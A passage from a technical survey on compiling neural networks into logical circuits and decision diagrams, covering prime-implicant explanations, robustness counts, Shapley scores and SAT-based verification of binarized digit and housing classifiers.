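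The three-input neuron outputs 1 when A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0. An explanation of this output that leaves out A has to work for both values of A. When A is 0, the output is 1 only if B = 1 and C = 0, and these values are also enough when A is 1, so together they form one explanation. An explanation that includes A = 1 has to work only for that value. Adding either B = 1 or C = 0 is then enough, which gives two more explanations. The algorithm discards any set containing A = 1 that would also work without it.

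It stores the results in another decision diagram instead of a list, which helps because one decision can have a very large number of explanations, as *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) points out. Shi and colleagues show the shortest explanation for one image of each digit. For a 0, it is three white pixels, which make the network output 0 whatever the other 253 pixels are. For a 1, it is three patches of black pixels to the left and right and two white pixels in the centre.

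### What each pixel does

The SDD also shows how the network uses each pixel across all images. Some pixels have no effect. An input can have no effect on a neuron's output even if its weight is not zero. With weights 3, 3 and 1 and a threshold of 3, for example, the third input never changes the output. Deciding whether an input has no effect on a neuron's output is NP-hard, but with an SDD it takes time linear in the SDD's size.

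Many of the unused pixels were in the bottom three rows and the rightmost three columns, which the filters do not reach because of their step sizes. At most 169 of the 256 pixels can therefore affect the network's output. Shi and colleagues also found an unused block near the middle. Only one neuron in the second layer receives these pixels, and the SDD showed that its output does not affect the final neuron.

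Other pixels can change the decision in only one direction. In the three-input neuron, changing A from 0 to 1 can change the output from 0 to 1 but never from 1 to 0, and C has the opposite effect. To test a pixel, a program fixes it at 0 and then at 1, and checks whether every image accepted in one case is also accepted in the other. Most pixels passed, which Shi and colleagues take as a sign that the network's behaviour is fairly simple.

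Part of this result follows from the architecture. Each weight has a fixed sign, so a pixel that reaches the output along a single path can move the output in only one direction. With one filter per layer, 64 of the 169 pixels have a single path. The test is more informative for the other 105, because their effects along different paths could conflict.

A third measure is the marginal, the probability that a pixel is white given that the network outputs 1, if all images are equally likely. The three-input neuron outputs 1 for four inputs. A is 1 in three of them and C in only one, so their marginals are 3/4 and 1/4. Computing the digit network's marginals by brute force would require checking 2²⁵⁶ images, but the SDD gives them in time linear in its size. As expected, pixels in the middle were somewhat more likely to be white when the output was "1".

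### How many flips change the output

The robustness of an input is the smallest number of bit flips that changes the output. For the three-input neuron, it depends only on how many of A, B and NOT C are true.

| How many of A, B and NOT C are true | Number of inputs | Output | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The average is (2 + 3 + 3 + 2)/8 = 1.25 flips.

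With an OBDD, a program can find the robustness of one input in a single pass. If the output is 1, it calculates the fewest flips needed to get from each node to the 0 end. Following the input's own value requires no flips, and taking the other branch requires one. For A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0, the C node requires 1 flip. The B node for A = 1 requires 2, because the program has to flip B to reach the C node and then flip C. The B node for A = 0 requires 1, either B or C. At the top, keeping A requires 2 flips, and flipping A also requires 2, one for A and one from the B node, so the robustness is 2.

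Robustness is the size of the smallest set that Darwiche calls a necessary reason. With 0/1 inputs, a necessary reason is a minimal set of values such that flipping all of them changes the decision. In the example, any two of the three values form such a set.

To average over all inputs, Shi and colleagues process whole sets of inputs at once. The program starts with h₁ = f, which is true for every input with output 1. It then computes a series of functions:

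```
h_k = AND over every variable X of
      (h_(k-1) with X = 0) AND (h_(k-1) with X = 1)
```

An input satisfies h₂ if its output stays 1 after any single flip, so its robustness is at least 2. Similarly, an input satisfies h₃ if its robustness is at least 3. The program counts the inputs that satisfy each function and stops when it reaches a function that no input satisfies. Subtracting the count for hₖ₊₁ from the count for hₖ gives the number of inputs with a robustness of exactly k.

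For the three-input neuron, four inputs satisfy h₁, one satisfies h₂ and none satisfies h₃. Three inputs therefore have a robustness of 1 and one has a robustness of 2, for a total of 5. The same procedure on NOT f gives another 5 for the inputs with output 0, so the average over all eight inputs is 10/8, again 1.25.

Counting is fast on an SDD, but each new function requires hundreds of AND operations for an image of 256 pixels. The intermediate SDDs can become exponentially large, so computing the average may be infeasible even when the network's SDD is small.

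### Why the average is harder than a single case

Without a tractable circuit, even the robustness of one input is hard to compute. Shi and colleagues prove that deciding whether it is at least k is coNP-complete. A "no" is easy to check given fewer than k flips that change the output, but a "yes" generally has no short proof.

The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether an OR of AND terms is true for every input, which is coNP-complete. If the formula is always true, no flips change its output, and its robustness is infinite by definition. If it is sometimes false, flipping some or all of its variables can make it false, so its robustness is finite. A program that computes robustness could therefore solve the original problem. The proof also joins an extra variable to the formula with OR to rule out formulas that are always false, since their robustness is infinite too. The result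 carries over to step networks because AND and OR are threshold functions, so two layers of neurons can compute any such formula.

A SAT solver can still handle many individual cases by searching for an input within k flips that has a different output. Repeating the search with other values of k gives the robustness.

Computing the average robustness is PP-hard. The typical PP problem is deciding whether most inputs satisfy a formula, while the typical NP problem is deciding whether at least one does. The proof takes any formula f, adds a new variable L and considers f AND L. Whenever f AND L is 1, changing L to 0 makes the output 0, so every input with output 1 has a robustness of 1. The sum of these values is the number of inputs that satisfy f, so computing the average over inputs with output 1 is at least as hard as model counting. Shi and colleagues conclude that SAT-based methods can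 handle larger networks, while compilation can answer more kinds of questions.

### Two networks with similar accuracy

Shi and colleagues trained two networks to tell 1s from 2s. They had the same architecture and differed only in their random starting values.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| SDD nodes | 1,298 | 203 |
| Average robustness over all 2²⁵⁶ images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
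| Maximum robustness | 27 | 13 |
| Average robustness on test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

The two networks' accuracy differs by 1.25 percentage points, but Network 1's average robustness over all images is more than three times as high as the other network's. On test images, it is only 1.7 times as high. For both networks, the average over all images overstates how many pixels an attacker would have to change in a real digit to get a different output.

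The more accurate network was also more robust, but two networks are too few to establish how accuracy and robustness are related. The comparison does show that networks with similar accuracy can differ greatly in robustness.

For Network 2, the test set contained a 1 and a 2 that each changed class after a single flip. Shi and colleagues suggest looking for such images in the training data to find unusual examples or weaknesses in the classifier. The most robust images show what the network treats as typical of a digit.

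### Three pixels and 2²⁵³ images

The three white pixels from the network for 0 and 1 fix its output for 2²⁵³ images, one eighth of all possible images. Shi and colleagues kept these three pixels white and filled in the rest so that the image looked like a 1, and the network still classified it as a 0. They also made an image that looks like a 0 but that the network classifies as a 1, and got similar results for other pairs of digits. In their view, the network had only picked out the pixels that best separate the training images and had not learned the conceptual difference between the digits.

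*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) describes excessive strictness as a frequent criticism of such explanations. Their guarantees cover all 2²⁵⁶ images, nearly all of which are noise that no scanner would produce, so an explanation may have to include extra pixels only to cover the noise. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021) argue in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* that absolute guarantees make logical explanations rigid and often long.

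The fooling images remain a problem despite the objection, because people see digits in them, not noise. An attacker can submit such images even if they are unlike anything in the training set, and a guarantee limited to typical digits could miss them. The objection is stronger when someone wants to know why the network classified an ordinary image as it did, because it then matters little whether the same pixels would also decide the output for random noise.

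One response is to weight images by how likely they are. Wang and colleagues train a model of the data and look for a small set of features that keeps the classifier's expected output high when the model fills in the rest. In tests on census data with 11 features, explanations that guaranteed the decision needed 39% of the features on average. With 18%, the decision stayed the same with an average probability of 95%. For images of 3s and 5s, ten pixels preserved the decision in about 99% of sampled completions. However, their classifiers were decision forests, and these probabilities are only as reliable as the model of the data.

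Allowing a tiny probability of error can make an explanation much shorter. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) gives an example in which a full guarantee requires 251 features, and shows that a guarantee with probability 0.999999 can need arbitrarily fewer. But it fills in the missing features uniformly at random, which for images again means noise, so the shorter explanations are no more relevant to real images.

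Another response is to use logical constraints to exclude impossible inputs. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) shows that ignoring constraints can make explanations unnecessarily long and can hide some of them. In its two case studies, adding constraints made some explanations shorter but increased the number of explanations. Constraints work well for one-hot bits, where a short formula can state that exactly one bit is 1, but nobody has a comparable formula for "looks like a handwritten digit".

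A third possibility is to guarantee the output only near the given image. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) defines such distance-restricted explanations and treats the unrestricted kind as a special case. Shih had already computed some for a network that distinguishes 0s from 8s. For one image of a 0, fixing four pixels guaranteed the output when up to five other pixels were flipped, but the explanation for six flips had twelve pixels. The length of an explanation therefore depends on how many flips one chooses to allow.

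According to *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), this approach gives up global validity but lets researchers use existing tools for checking robustness. Finding minimal explanations still takes a lot of computation, and *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) puts the limit for optimal explanations at networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. For larger networks, existing methods find explanations that hold within the radius but may include more features than necessary.

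Images of a fixed size always have an explanation, because fixing every pixel fixes the output. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* that some texts and graphs have none, because one input can contain another. The review "great" may be positive, but "not great" contains it and is negative, so even the full text of the first review does not guarantee its label. Nine of the ten data sets they studied contained such cases. Because these cases are real examples, excluding noise does not remove the problem.

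### Shapley scores for a housing classifier

An explanation of this kind lists values that are sufficient together but does not say how much each one contributes. Shapley scores, often called Shap scores, assign a number to each input value. They are based on a method from game theory for dividing a shared gain among players. Here the players are the features, and v(S) is the classifier's average output when the features in S keep their values and the others vary at random. For n features, the score of a feature F is:

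```
Shap(F) = sum over every set S without F of
          |S|! (n - |S| - 1)! / n!  ×  [ v(S with F) - v(S) ]
```

This is the average change in v from fixing F, over all possible orders of fixing the features. The three-input neuron outputs 1 when A = B = C = 1. If all inputs are equally likely, the values of v are as follows.

| Features kept at 1 | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 1/2 |
| A, or B | 3/4 |
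| C | 1/4 |
| A and B | 1 |
| A and C, or B and C | 1/2 |
| all three | 1 |

With three features, the weight is 1/3 for sets of size 0 or 2 and 1/6 for sets of size 1. The score of A is therefore 1/3 × 1/4 + 1/6 × 1/4 + 1/6 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. B also scores 1/3, and C scores −1/6. The prime-implicant explanation for this input is A = 1 and B = 1, which leaves out C. C's negative Shapley score shows that C = 1 counted against the result.

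The scores always add up to the output minus the average output, here 1 − 1/2. Anyone who has all the scores for one input can therefore work out the average output, and multiplying that by 2ⁿ gives the number of inputs with output 1. So computing Shapley scores is at least as hard as model counting, which is hard for circuits in general. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) proves, under widely believed assumptions, that for some simple formulas no polynomial-time algorithm can even decide which of two features has the lower score.

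*The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (2020) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for deterministic and decomposable circuits. The weight in the formula depends only on the size of S, so a program can group the sets by size and keep one total per size at each gate. It can add the totals at an OR gate because the circuit is deterministic. The parts of an AND gate share no variables, so it can multiply their totals and add the sizes. The original algorithm assumes that all inputs are equally likely. The longer version of the paper extends it to any distribution in which the features are independent.

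*Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers* (Bertossi and León, 2023) applied this algorithm to a binarized neural network (BNN), whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. The network predicts whether house prices in a Californian census block are above or below average, and the data cover 20,640 blocks. Five one-hot bits encode a block's position relative to the ocean, and eight more record whether features such as income and number of rooms are above average. The network has 13 hidden neurons and one output neuron.

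A neuron of this type only counts how many inputs have the same sign as their weights. With weights −1, −1 and 1 and a bias of 0.16, for example, it outputs 1 if at least two of the three signs match. Bertossi and León write each hidden neuron as a formula, insert these formulas into the output neuron's formula and simplify the result with a SAT solver. They avoid the extra variables that SAT encodings normally introduce, because removing those later could make the circuit non-deterministic.

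In the worked example, a network with three inputs and three hidden neurons reduces to a short formula that outputs 1 when at most one input is 1. One of the hidden neurons has no influence on the output.

Producing the housing network's formula, which has 2,391 clauses, took 1.3 hours. Converting it into an SDD and then into a circuit with 18,671 nodes took less than a second. Bertossi and León then computed all 13 scores for 100 blocks. Applying the definition directly to the network took 7.7 hours, while the circuit algorithm took 4.2 minutes, making it about 110 times as fast. With compilation time included, it was still between five and six times as fast. Both methods gave identical scores because the circuit is an exact translation of the network.

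These times are weak evidence about larger networks. Thirteen bits have only 8,192 combinations, so the truth table has fewer than half as many rows as the circuit has nodes. The direct method was also slower than necessary. From a complete truth table, a program can compute v(S) for every set S with 13 × 8,192 additions, about 106,000 per block, which takes well under a second. The experiment confirms that the conversion and the algorithm work, but they aren't necessary for a network this small.

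The scores also depend on which inputs they average over. Bertossi and León treat all 8,192 combinations as equally likely and acknowledge that this ignores dependencies between features. The one-hot bits make the problem worse because only 5 of their 32 combinations describe a real location. About 84% of the inputs in the average are therefore impossible, such as those that put a block in two locations at once. Bertossi and León suggest using the distribution in the data or adding logical constraints, but either would require changes to the algorithm.

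The feasibility of exact scores for larger networks depends mainly on width, the number of neurons per layer. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, prove that computing the scores for BNNs takes polynomial time if the width has a fixed limit, but remains hard if only the number of layers is fixed. If the number of signs that must match before a neuron outputs 1 is also limited, the computation is efficient even for very deep networks. These results don't guarantee efficient computation for a shallow but wide network, the usual shape for a simple image classifier.

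## Binarized networks as decision diagrams and as satisfiability problems

The housing network had 13 inputs, few enough for a truth table. Other researchers have applied the same idea to BNNs that classify handwritten digits from up to 784 pixels. This is possible because a BNN neuron only counts the inputs whose signs match their weights, so it outputs 1 when at least k of n given literals (inputs or their negations) are true. Such a condition is called a cardinality constraint.

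### From three layers to one count

A BNN consists of blocks, and a block usually has three layers. The linear layer multiplies every input by a weight of +1 or −1, sums the products and adds a bias b. Batch normalization then subtracts a mean μ from the result, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by a factor α and adds a shift γ. These four parameters are constant once training ends. The sign layer outputs +1 if the normalized value is at least 0 and −1 otherwise.

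Take a neuron with inputs A, B and C, coded as +1 and −1, and weights 1, 1 and −1. Let b = 0.3, μ = 0.5, σ = 2, α = 0.8 and γ = −0.1.

```
linear layer:          y = A + B − C + 0.3
batch normalization:   z = 0.8 × (y − 0.5) / 2 − 0.1
sign:                  output +1 if z ≥ 0
```

The condition z ≥ 0 holds when y ≥ 0.75, that is, when A + B − C ≥ 0.45. Each input adds 1 to this sum if its sign matches that of its weight and subtracts 1 otherwise. With m matches the sum is m − (3 − m) = 2m − 3, so the neuron outputs +1 when m ≥ 1.725. Since m is a whole number, at least two inputs must match. A and B match when they are +1, and C matches when it is −1. The neuron therefore outputs 1 when at least two of A, B and NOT C are true, just like the three-input neuron in the earlier sections.

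For n inputs and a positive α, the threshold is (n + μ − b − γσ/α)/2, rounded up. If α is negative, the threshold applies to mismatches instead of matches, so each literal is negated and the μ, b and γσ/α terms change sign. If α is 0, the output is constant.

Rounding a binarized neuron's threshold to a whole number changes no output, whereas shortening an ordinary neuron's weights can. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a two-input neuron with five real-valued parameters becomes "x₁ OR NOT x₂". People test and use the binarized network itself, so there is no separate sigmoid version whose outputs could differ. If a computer evaluates batch normalization in floating-point arithmetic, its output could still differ from the formula's, but only if the unrounded threshold lies within a rounding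 error of a whole number.

The last block compares one score per class and picks the highest. Two scores can also be compared by counting. An input with the same weight for both classes affects both scores equally and can be ignored, and each remaining input favours one class or the other by the same amount. With ten digits, each class has to outscore nine others, which gives 90 cardinality constraints.

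### A diagram shaped like a grid

An ordinary neuron with real-valued weights may need a decision diagram of exponential size, but a neuron that only checks whether at least k of its n literals are true never does. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) arranges the tests in a grid, where each true literal moves the path down one row and each false literal moves it one column to the right. The path ends at 1 after k true literals, and at 0 after n − k + 1 false ones, because too few literals then remain to reach k. The grid therefore has k rows and n − k + 1 columns, for a total of k(n − k + 1) nodes.

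For two of three literals, this gives 2 × 2 = 4 nodes (one for A, two for B and one for C), as in the OBDD from the first section. A neuron with 784 inputs and a threshold of 392 needs 154,056 nodes, whereas the general bound for a neuron with real-valued weights would be on the order of 2³⁹². The input order does not affect the size, so all neurons in a layer can use the same order.

A whole layer is much harder to represent as a decision diagram than a single neuron. If ten neurons each receive all 64 pixels of an image, the layer's diagram has to track ten counts at once, and two paths can merge only if all ten neurons behave the same way from there on. The number of combinations of counts can grow exponentially even though each neuron's diagram is small.

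### Four tools and their limits

Four research groups have dealt with this growth in different ways. Narodytska and colleagues use a SAT solver instead of a diagram to check whether a counterexample exists. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) estimates the number of counterexamples with a tool called NPAQ. Shih, Darwiche and Choi learn a diagram by repeatedly querying the network and a SAT solver. Zhang and colleagues build the diagram block by block, but only for a chosen region of inputs.

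| Tool | Result | Guarantee | Largest network reported | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narodytska and colleagues | A counterexample, or a proof that none exists | Exact | 784 pixels, 500 hidden neurons | 13 to 80 seconds on average for solved images, with a limit of 300 seconds |
| Baluta and colleagues | An estimated number of inputs | Within a chosen factor, with a chosen probability | 51,410 parameters, in networks of up to three hidden layers | 97.1% of formulas within 24 hours |
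| Shih | A diagram for the region around an image | Exact | 64 pixels, 5 hidden neurons | 403 seconds for up to six flipped pixels |
| Zhang and colleagues | A diagram for the region around an image | Exact | 784 pixels, 200 hidden neurons | 12 seconds for up to two flipped pixels, about three hours for six |

The sizes and times are only roughly comparable, because the tools answer different questions about different regions.

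### Searching for a counterexample

Narodytska and colleagues use a sequential counter to write a cardinality constraint as clauses. The counter introduces a variable r(i, j) that is true when at least j of the first i literals are true. This happens if at least j of the first i − 1 literals are true, or if at least j − 1 of them are true and literal i is also true.

```
r(i, j) = r(i−1, j) OR (literal i AND r(i−1, j−1))
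```

For the example neuron, r(3, 2) is the output. Working backwards from it gives (A AND B) OR (NOT C AND (A OR B)), the same formula as the four-node AIG in the first section.

The full formula combines the counters of all neurons with two conditions: the changed image must stay within a set distance of the original, and the network must predict the wrong digit for it. If the solver finds a satisfying assignment, it contains an image that fools the network. If the solver proves that none exists, no attack within that distance works on the original image. A similar formula can test whether two networks are equivalent by giving both the same input and requiring different outputs. If this formula has no solution, the networks always agree.

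The experiments used a network with 200 neurons in its first hidden layer and 100 in each of three more. An initial layer turned each grey pixel into a bit. Narodytska and colleagues allowed every pixel to change by one, three or five grey levels. Changes this small can flip the bits only of pixels close to their cut-off, so the solver often has far fewer than 784 free inputs. Even so, the formulas averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses, and the largest had 12 million clauses.

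One version splits the network after its first block to save time. The solver picks a possible pattern of first-block outputs and checks whether the remaining layers could misclassify it. If they can't, the solver finds the part of the pattern that rules out a misclassification, excludes every pattern containing that part and tries again. This version was faster on average than solving the whole formula at once, but it solved fewer of the plain digit images.

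The hardest images had photographic textures behind the digits. For changes of one grey level, the split version solved 191 of 200 images and proved that 138 of them could not be attacked. For five levels, it solved 116 and proved only four safe. In the other 84 cases, it found neither an attack nor a proof within 300 seconds. On plain digits, by contrast, the solver finished more images as the permitted change grew. A larger change makes attacks more common and easier to find, but it also makes it harder to prove that none exist.

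### Solvers that count directly

Much of the formula's size comes from the counter variables. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, avoid them with a solver that treats each neuron as a single constraint and counts its true and unassigned literals. Suppose the example neuron must output 0 and A is already 1. One of the three literals is true, and a second would make the output 1, so the solver can set B to 0 and C to 1 without working through any clauses. Jia and Rinard also use one common scale for the last layer's normalization, which simplifies its translation into logic.

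In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025), Yang, Tan and colleagues explain that this approach can handle networks with thousands of neurons but produces no proof that others can check. They build a solver that produces one. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but without a proof, a claim that no counterexample exists is only as reliable as the solver's search. Tools have repeatedly given wrong answers in the yearly competitions for neural network verification.

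The new solver records each deduction it makes from a neuron's constraint. A separate program, proved correct down to its machine code, checks this record. During development, the checks exposed an error in the solver. When the solver rewrote the constraint of a neuron whose output was 0, it failed to update which literals it was tracking and drew false conclusions. This error would have been hard to catch with ordinary tests. But the proof covers only the list of constraints, so a mistake in translating the trained network into constraints would still go unnoticed.

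Yang and colleagues tested the solver on 125 robustness questions for which no counterexample exists. With a limit of 500 seconds per program, it solved all of them, and the checker confirmed 124 of the proofs. The best certified alternative, a standard SAT solver with a verified checker, completed 77. On questions that both approaches could settle, the new solver and checker were nine times as fast. Without proofs, the solver was also about twice as fast as Jia and Rinard's on a larger set of 960 questions.

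Integer programming instead treats verification as an optimization problem over whole-number variables. Narodytska and colleagues used it as a baseline, and it solved up to 30% fewer images than their SAT methods. One weakness is that it needs "big-M" constraints, which use a large constant to switch a condition on or off and tend to give the solver poor estimates of how close it is to an answer. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) adds inequalities derived from single-layer problems, which contain no big-M constraints and are much easier than the full problem.

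### Estimating how many counterexamples exist

A yes/no answer may be uninformative, because almost any trained classifier makes some mistakes near some images. Baluta and colleagues therefore count the inputs that have a given property, such as the images that differ from a given digit in at most k pixels and receive another label. They prove that exact counting is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any Boolean formula, by turning an arbitrary formula into a BNN with the same number of solutions.

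NPAQ estimates the number of solutions by adding random parity conditions. Each condition requires, for instance, that an odd number of randomly chosen input bits be 1, which about half of the solutions satisfy. The tool adds conditions until few enough solutions remain for a SAT solver to list them all. If a formula has a million solutions, about 61 remain after 14 conditions, and multiplying 61 by 2¹⁴ gives an estimate of 999,424.

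The estimate is correct only if the extra variables in the formula do not change the count. A sequential counter meets this condition because the inputs fix the value of every r(i, j) and each input corresponds to exactly one solution. Baluta and colleagues call the general condition equi-witnessability and design their encodings to meet it.

The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate lies between the true count divided by 1 + ε and the true count multiplied by 1 + ε. Common settings are ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. With these settings, if the true count is 1,000, the estimate should fall between 556 and 1,800 in at least 80% of runs. That is precise enough to tell a network with a thousand counterexamples from one with a million, but not to rank two networks with similar counts.

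Random sampling is simpler, but it cannot provide this guarantee for rare events. If one input in a trillion is a counterexample, a million samples will almost certainly contain none, and the estimate of zero will not be within any finite factor of the true proportion.

Baluta and colleagues encoded 84 networks into 1,056 formulas. In one case study, they tested two forms of adversarial training, which adds deliberately disturbed images to the training data to make a network more robust. Both networks trained this way were less robust than the ordinary one. In another, they studied networks with a "trojan", a hidden pattern that makes the network output a label chosen by an attacker. The attack's success rate on test images could differ greatly from its rate over all images containing the pattern. Since nearly all of those images are noise, the test images are probably the better guide to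 what an attacker could achieve. NPAQ can also measure bias by counting pairs of inputs that differ only in a sensitive feature such as gender.

Yang and colleagues extended their solver to counting and tested it on the 960 questions, which come from the benchmark of Baluta and colleagues. With 5,000 seconds per question, an exact counter working on ordinary clauses finished 424, the best earlier approximate counter finished 816, and the new one finished 868. When the new counter also had to produce a certificate for each estimate, it finished 832, and a checker confirmed 827. The earlier certified counter finished 663, but its checker confirmed only 41, mainly because its certificates had to list the value of every auxiliary variable in every solution. A certificate shows that the program followed the algorithm correctly, but the estimate can still be too far off if the random choices are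 unlucky.

### Learning the diagram from queries

Shih's method produces an exact diagram without using the network's structure to build it. The program starts with a very simple diagram and uses a SAT solver to search the region for an input on which the diagram and the network disagree. If it finds one, the program runs the network on variations of that input until it finds a node where the diagram has merged two cases that need different treatment. It splits that node and searches again. When the solver proves that no disagreement is left, the diagram is exact for the region.

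The method learns from examples, like the imitation methods in the first section, but its final check removes the usual uncertainty. That check also limits the method. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) explain in *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks* that a diagram with n nodes over m variables requires n calls to the SAT solver and 6n² + n·log(m) runs of the network. A diagram with 10,000 nodes therefore requires 10,000 SAT calls and about 600 million runs. Each run takes little compute, but each SAT problem contains the whole network.

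Shih also took the network that distinguishes 0s from 8s in 8-by-8-pixel images and compiled its behavior on images close to a smiling face. The network classified the face as an 8. The diagram yielded a set of pixels that, if left unchanged, guarantee this label for every image within five pixel flips of the face. The guarantee is correct even though the label makes no sense, because a proof of robustness shows only that a decision is stable, not whether it is right.

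### Compiling one region at a time

BDD4BNN, Zhang and colleagues' tool, works from the network's structure. It first represents the input region as a diagram. This diagram is small when the region contains the images that differ from a given image in at most r pixels, because that condition is itself a cardinality constraint. For the first block, the tool builds the grid for each neuron, restricts it to the region and links it to a new variable for the neuron's output. It then combines the neurons' diagrams in pairs and keeps combining the results in pairs, which is about twice as fast as adding the diagrams one by one.

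The program then finds which output patterns the block can produce for inputs in the region and builds the next block for those patterns only. Finally, it joins the blocks and removes the variables between them. This gives one diagram per digit, which is true for exactly the images in the region that the network assigns to that digit. One pass through each diagram gives the exact number of these images.

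Zhang and colleagues tested eight networks, each on the regions around ten images, with a limit of eight hours and 128 gigabytes of memory. The table lists average times for six of the networks.

| Pixels | Neurons in hidden layers | Test accuracy | Up to 2 flips | Up to 4 flips | Up to 6 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 10 | 49.2% | 0.01 s | 0.11 s | 2.9 s |
| 100 | 50, 20 | 71.1% | 0.14 s | 45 s | 12,491 s, one timeout |
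| 100 | 100 | 75.2% | 0.65 s | 653 s | out of memory for all ten |
| 100 | 100, 50 | 77.4% | 2.0 s | 1,429 s | out of memory for all ten |
| 784 | 30, 50, 50, 50 | 88.2% | 5.5 s | 6.6 s | 238 s |
| 784 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 87.0% | 12.4 s | 16.9 s | 11,058 s, one timeout |

Across all eight networks, every run succeeded for up to four flips, 75 of 80 runs succeeded for five, and 48 of 80 succeeded for six. At six flips, the two networks with 784-pixel inputs needed about 2.9 million and 16.2 million nodes. The network with 100-pixel inputs and hidden layers of 50 and 20 neurons needed 172 million.

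The networks with the most pixels were among the easiest, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of neurons per layer matters most. The counting condition may also help explain this result. Flipping one pixel changes a neuron's number of matches by one. If a first-layer neuron has a threshold of 392 and 410 matches on the original image, changing its output takes at least 19 flips. Its output is therefore constant within six flips, and the neuron can be left out of the diagram. With 784 inputs, the numbers of matches are probably spread widely, so few neurons are close enough to their thresholds for six flips to change their output.

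The 2023 version of the tool spreads the work over several processor cores. Running the diagram operations in parallel and building the parts of a block in parallel both helped on large problems, but building the whole network in parallel did not. The largest networks the tool could handle were no larger than before.

### How much faster than estimating

Zhang and colleagues compared BDD4BNN with NPAQ on 120 questions about four of these networks. BDD4BNN answered all of them, while NPAQ ran out of time on five. On average, BDD4BNN, the exact tool, was between 5 and 1,340 times as fast as NPAQ, depending on the network and the number of flips.

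The largest ratio comes from a very small region. An image of 100 pixels has 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 versions with at most two flips. BDD4BNN counted the misclassified ones in 0.14 seconds, and NPAQ took 188 seconds. A plain loop that runs the network on all 5,051 images would also finish in well under a second. With at most four flips there are 4.1 million images, and BDD4BNN needed between 45 and 1,505 seconds for the three networks of this image size. The loop would take about four seconds at a million images per second, a realistic speed for such small networks. These tests show that BDD4BNN is faster than NPAQ, but a plain loop could have done the same counts.

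Larger images provide much better evidence for the method than the factor of 1,340. With 784 pixels and up to six flips, the region contains about 3 × 10¹⁴ images, and the same loop would take ten years. BDD4BNN compiled such regions in four minutes on average for the narrower of its two largest networks.

The comparison also tested NPAQ's accuracy. Of its 115 estimates, 89 (77%) lay within the promised range, when 80% should have. Zhang and colleagues point out the shortfall, but 80% would be 92 estimates on average, and a difference of three could easily be due to chance. One of the exact figures in the comparison looks wrong. For the network with hidden layers of 100 and 50 neurons, the average share of misclassified images within four flips is given as 97%. Another table in the same paper lists a share of at most 3% for four of the ten images, which would keep the average below 70%.

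### What a local guarantee gives up

BDD4BNN can also compile a network for all possible inputs, but only if the network is tiny. A network with 16 pixels and 32 hidden neurons took 0.78 seconds. One with 36 pixels and hidden layers of 15 and 10 neurons took three hours and needed 153 million nodes. The network with 64 pixels and ten hidden neurons, which takes three seconds for six flips, did not finish in eight hours. Guarantees covering all inputs were therefore available only for the four networks that Zhang and colleagues could compile completely, which were too inaccurate for practical use. Their accuracies were between 12% and 29% on ten digits, where guessing would achieve about 10%.

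Shi and colleagues could compile accurate networks for all inputs, but the networks distinguished only two digits, and each neuron received at most nine inputs. In the networks of Zhang and colleagues, every first-layer neuron receives every pixel, so the diagram cannot finish evaluating one neuron before starting the next.

A local diagram cannot support the global conclusions that Shi and colleagues drew, such as that a pixel never matters or that a few pixels fix the output regardless of the rest of the image. It would also miss their fooling images, which lie far from any real example of the class the network assigns them. Prime-implicant explanations are still possible, but they hold only inside the region.

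BDD4BNN can also count how many images in the region the network assigns to each wrong digit, which helps when some mistakes are worse than others. For the narrower of the two largest networks, eight of the ten images kept their label under every combination of up to six flips. For an image of a 1, the network labelled 16% of the versions within two flips as a 2. It labelled 77% of the versions of a 5 as a 3, but it had already misclassified the original. To extend a region by one flip, BDD4BNN only has to compile the images at the new distance.

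The number of flips is a crude measure of similarity. Moving a digit sideways by one pixel is hardly noticeable to a person but can change dozens of bits along the digit's edges, so a guarantee for six flips doesn't cover it. Zhang and colleagues offer a second kind of region, in which chosen pixels can take any values and all others stay fixed. For their narrower 784-pixel network, they freed the top row of 28 pixels, which gives 2²⁸ or about 268 million images, and processed each region in under a minute. This kind of region suits questions about a damaged sensor row or a sticker on part of an image better than a limit on flips does.

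Each guarantee covers only one image, so a new image requires a new computation, but checking a large random sample gives some information about the rest. Narodytska and colleagues drew their 200 test images at random from those the network classified correctly, 20 for each digit. They proved 138 of the textured images safe against changes of one grey level, so roughly two thirds of similar images can probably be proved safe. Unlike the exact proofs for the 138 images, this is a statistical estimate that depends on future images resembling the test set.

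## Medical classifiers translated into and-inverter graphs

A neuron in a BNN outputs one of two values, so a single wire can carry its output. The hidden neurons of most other networks output numbers that take several bits, and a circuit needs a wire for each bit. Brudermueller and colleagues built such circuits, as AIGs, for four ReLU networks they had trained on patient records.

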